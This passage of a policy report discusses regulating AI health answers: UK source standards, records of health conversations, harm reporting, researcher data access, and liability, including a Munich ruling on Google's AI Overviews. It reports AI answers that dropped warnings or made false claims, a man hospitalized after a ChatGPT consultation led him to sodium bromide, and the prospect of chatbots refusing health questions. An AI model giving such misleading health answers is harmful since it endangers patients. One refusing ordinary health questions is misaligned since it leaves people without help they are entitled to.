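| AI systems give priority to verified NHS and accredited UK sources | A British patient with pancreatic cancer would be less likely to get American advice to avoid fat | A model can still drop a warning from an NHS page |
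| Guidance on high-risk topics where people need trusted services | Questions about cancer symptoms | A list of normal liver results may not look high-risk |
| Warnings that AI wrote the information and may be wrong | People who don't realise that a machine wrote it | General warnings had little effect on trust in experiments |
| Monitoring of the effects on patients and on health inequalities | Harm that patients don't connect with an AI answer | Monitors would need to know what the AI answered |

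The demand for UK sources is the strongest of these. Several of the disputes over Google's health summaries came from differences between countries, and the forum's director, Sophie Randall, complains that AI answers often use American sources. Using UK sources would do less to stop answers from leaving out conditions that apply to the advice, since even GOV.UK Chat omits some. To address that, the minimum standards would have to measure coverage as well as precision. For example, a summary of liver tests could pass only if it included the warning that people with serious disease can have normal results.

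The letter also asks for a way to verify trusted sources, building on schemes such as the PIF TICK, the forum's own quality mark. The forum therefore has an interest in the outcome. Independent checks on health pages are still a reasonable idea, but the government would need to decide who runs them and what happens when a verified page goes out of date.

### Records, reports and access for researchers

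DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that nobody can regulate harms they can't observe. They describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet. He replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors treated him for days before learning that he had consulted ChatGPT. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what ChatGPT had advised.

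DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a right to records of their health conversations with AI. With such records, the man's doctors could have seen whether ChatGPT recommended bromide for food or mentioned it as a substitute in some other use, such as cleaning. Records would also help a benefits claimant whose answer changed overnight. Records are harder to provide for AI Overviews because people can search without logging in, and Google would need some way to link each person to the answers they saw.

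The same paper proposes a reporting system like the one for harmful drug reactions. Although a single report may prove little, many similar reports can reveal a pattern that no individual doctor would notice. AI companies would also have to disclose the health conversations that their own systems flagged as concerning.

DeVerna and colleagues recognise that reports depend on someone noticing the harm. A person wrongly reassured about a symptom may never connect a late diagnosis with an AI answer. Professionals could report some of the errors that the people asking miss. According to Leary, businesses already ask DBT's trade advisers to check AI summaries, and a Bristol GP quoted by the Patient Information Forum frequently has to correct what patients have learned from AI.

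Giving independent researchers access to company data would help most with dropped qualifications, because researchers can compare answers with source pages without waiting for a complaint. Xu and colleagues had to rely on trending searches, very few of which were about health. With company data on the questions people ask, researchers could draw a representative sample and check the exceptions as well as the stated claims. DeVerna and colleagues want this access to be continuous and to cover all the languages and populations that an AI product serves.

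The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers data, but DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short of the law. Any new law would also have to protect privacy by specifying who can see the data and with what safeguards, because people reveal illnesses and family circumstances in their questions.

DeVerna and colleagues also want AI systems to answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. In the United States, this would help with questions about vaccines and autism, where the main medical bodies dispute the government's page. It would help less in the bromide case if a model took a correct chemical fact from a vetted page and used it as dietary advice.

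### Who is liable for a false summary

In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about specific publishers that had appeared in AI Overviews, according to DeVerna and colleagues. The court reasoned that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, not just a pointer to someone else's page, because it evaluates, combines and rewrites existing material. It therefore denied Google the legal protection that applies to ordinary search results. It also rejected the argument that Google escapes responsibility by advising users to verify the answer.

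The ruling is preliminary and contested, and it concerns damage to reputations. The publishers could object because the false statements were about them. A founder who had budgeted £13 for a company would have a different kind of claim, and would probably have to show that Google owed her accurate information and that the mistake cost her money. She would have owed the £100 fee whatever Google had told her, so she might have little to recover. A patient who delayed treatment could have suffered far greater harm, but would need to prove what the answer was and that it caused the delay, which is one reason records matter for liability too.

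The US law known as Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether the law also covers AI answers, partly because a user's question helps shape the answer. DeVerna and colleagues want Congress to remove this protection for harmful AI health content. They also want malpractice law, which makes doctors liable for negligent advice, to cover chatbots that give medical guidance.

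Removing the protection would be the simpler change, because courts could then apply existing law to an AI company's own statements. Malpractice law is harder to adapt because a court judges a doctor's advice by what a competent doctor would have done with the same patient, while a chatbot has only what the user types and can't examine anyone. Companies might also respond by making their chatbots refuse more health questions. DeVerna and colleagues themselves point out that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for some people, and those people would lose the most if it refused to answer.
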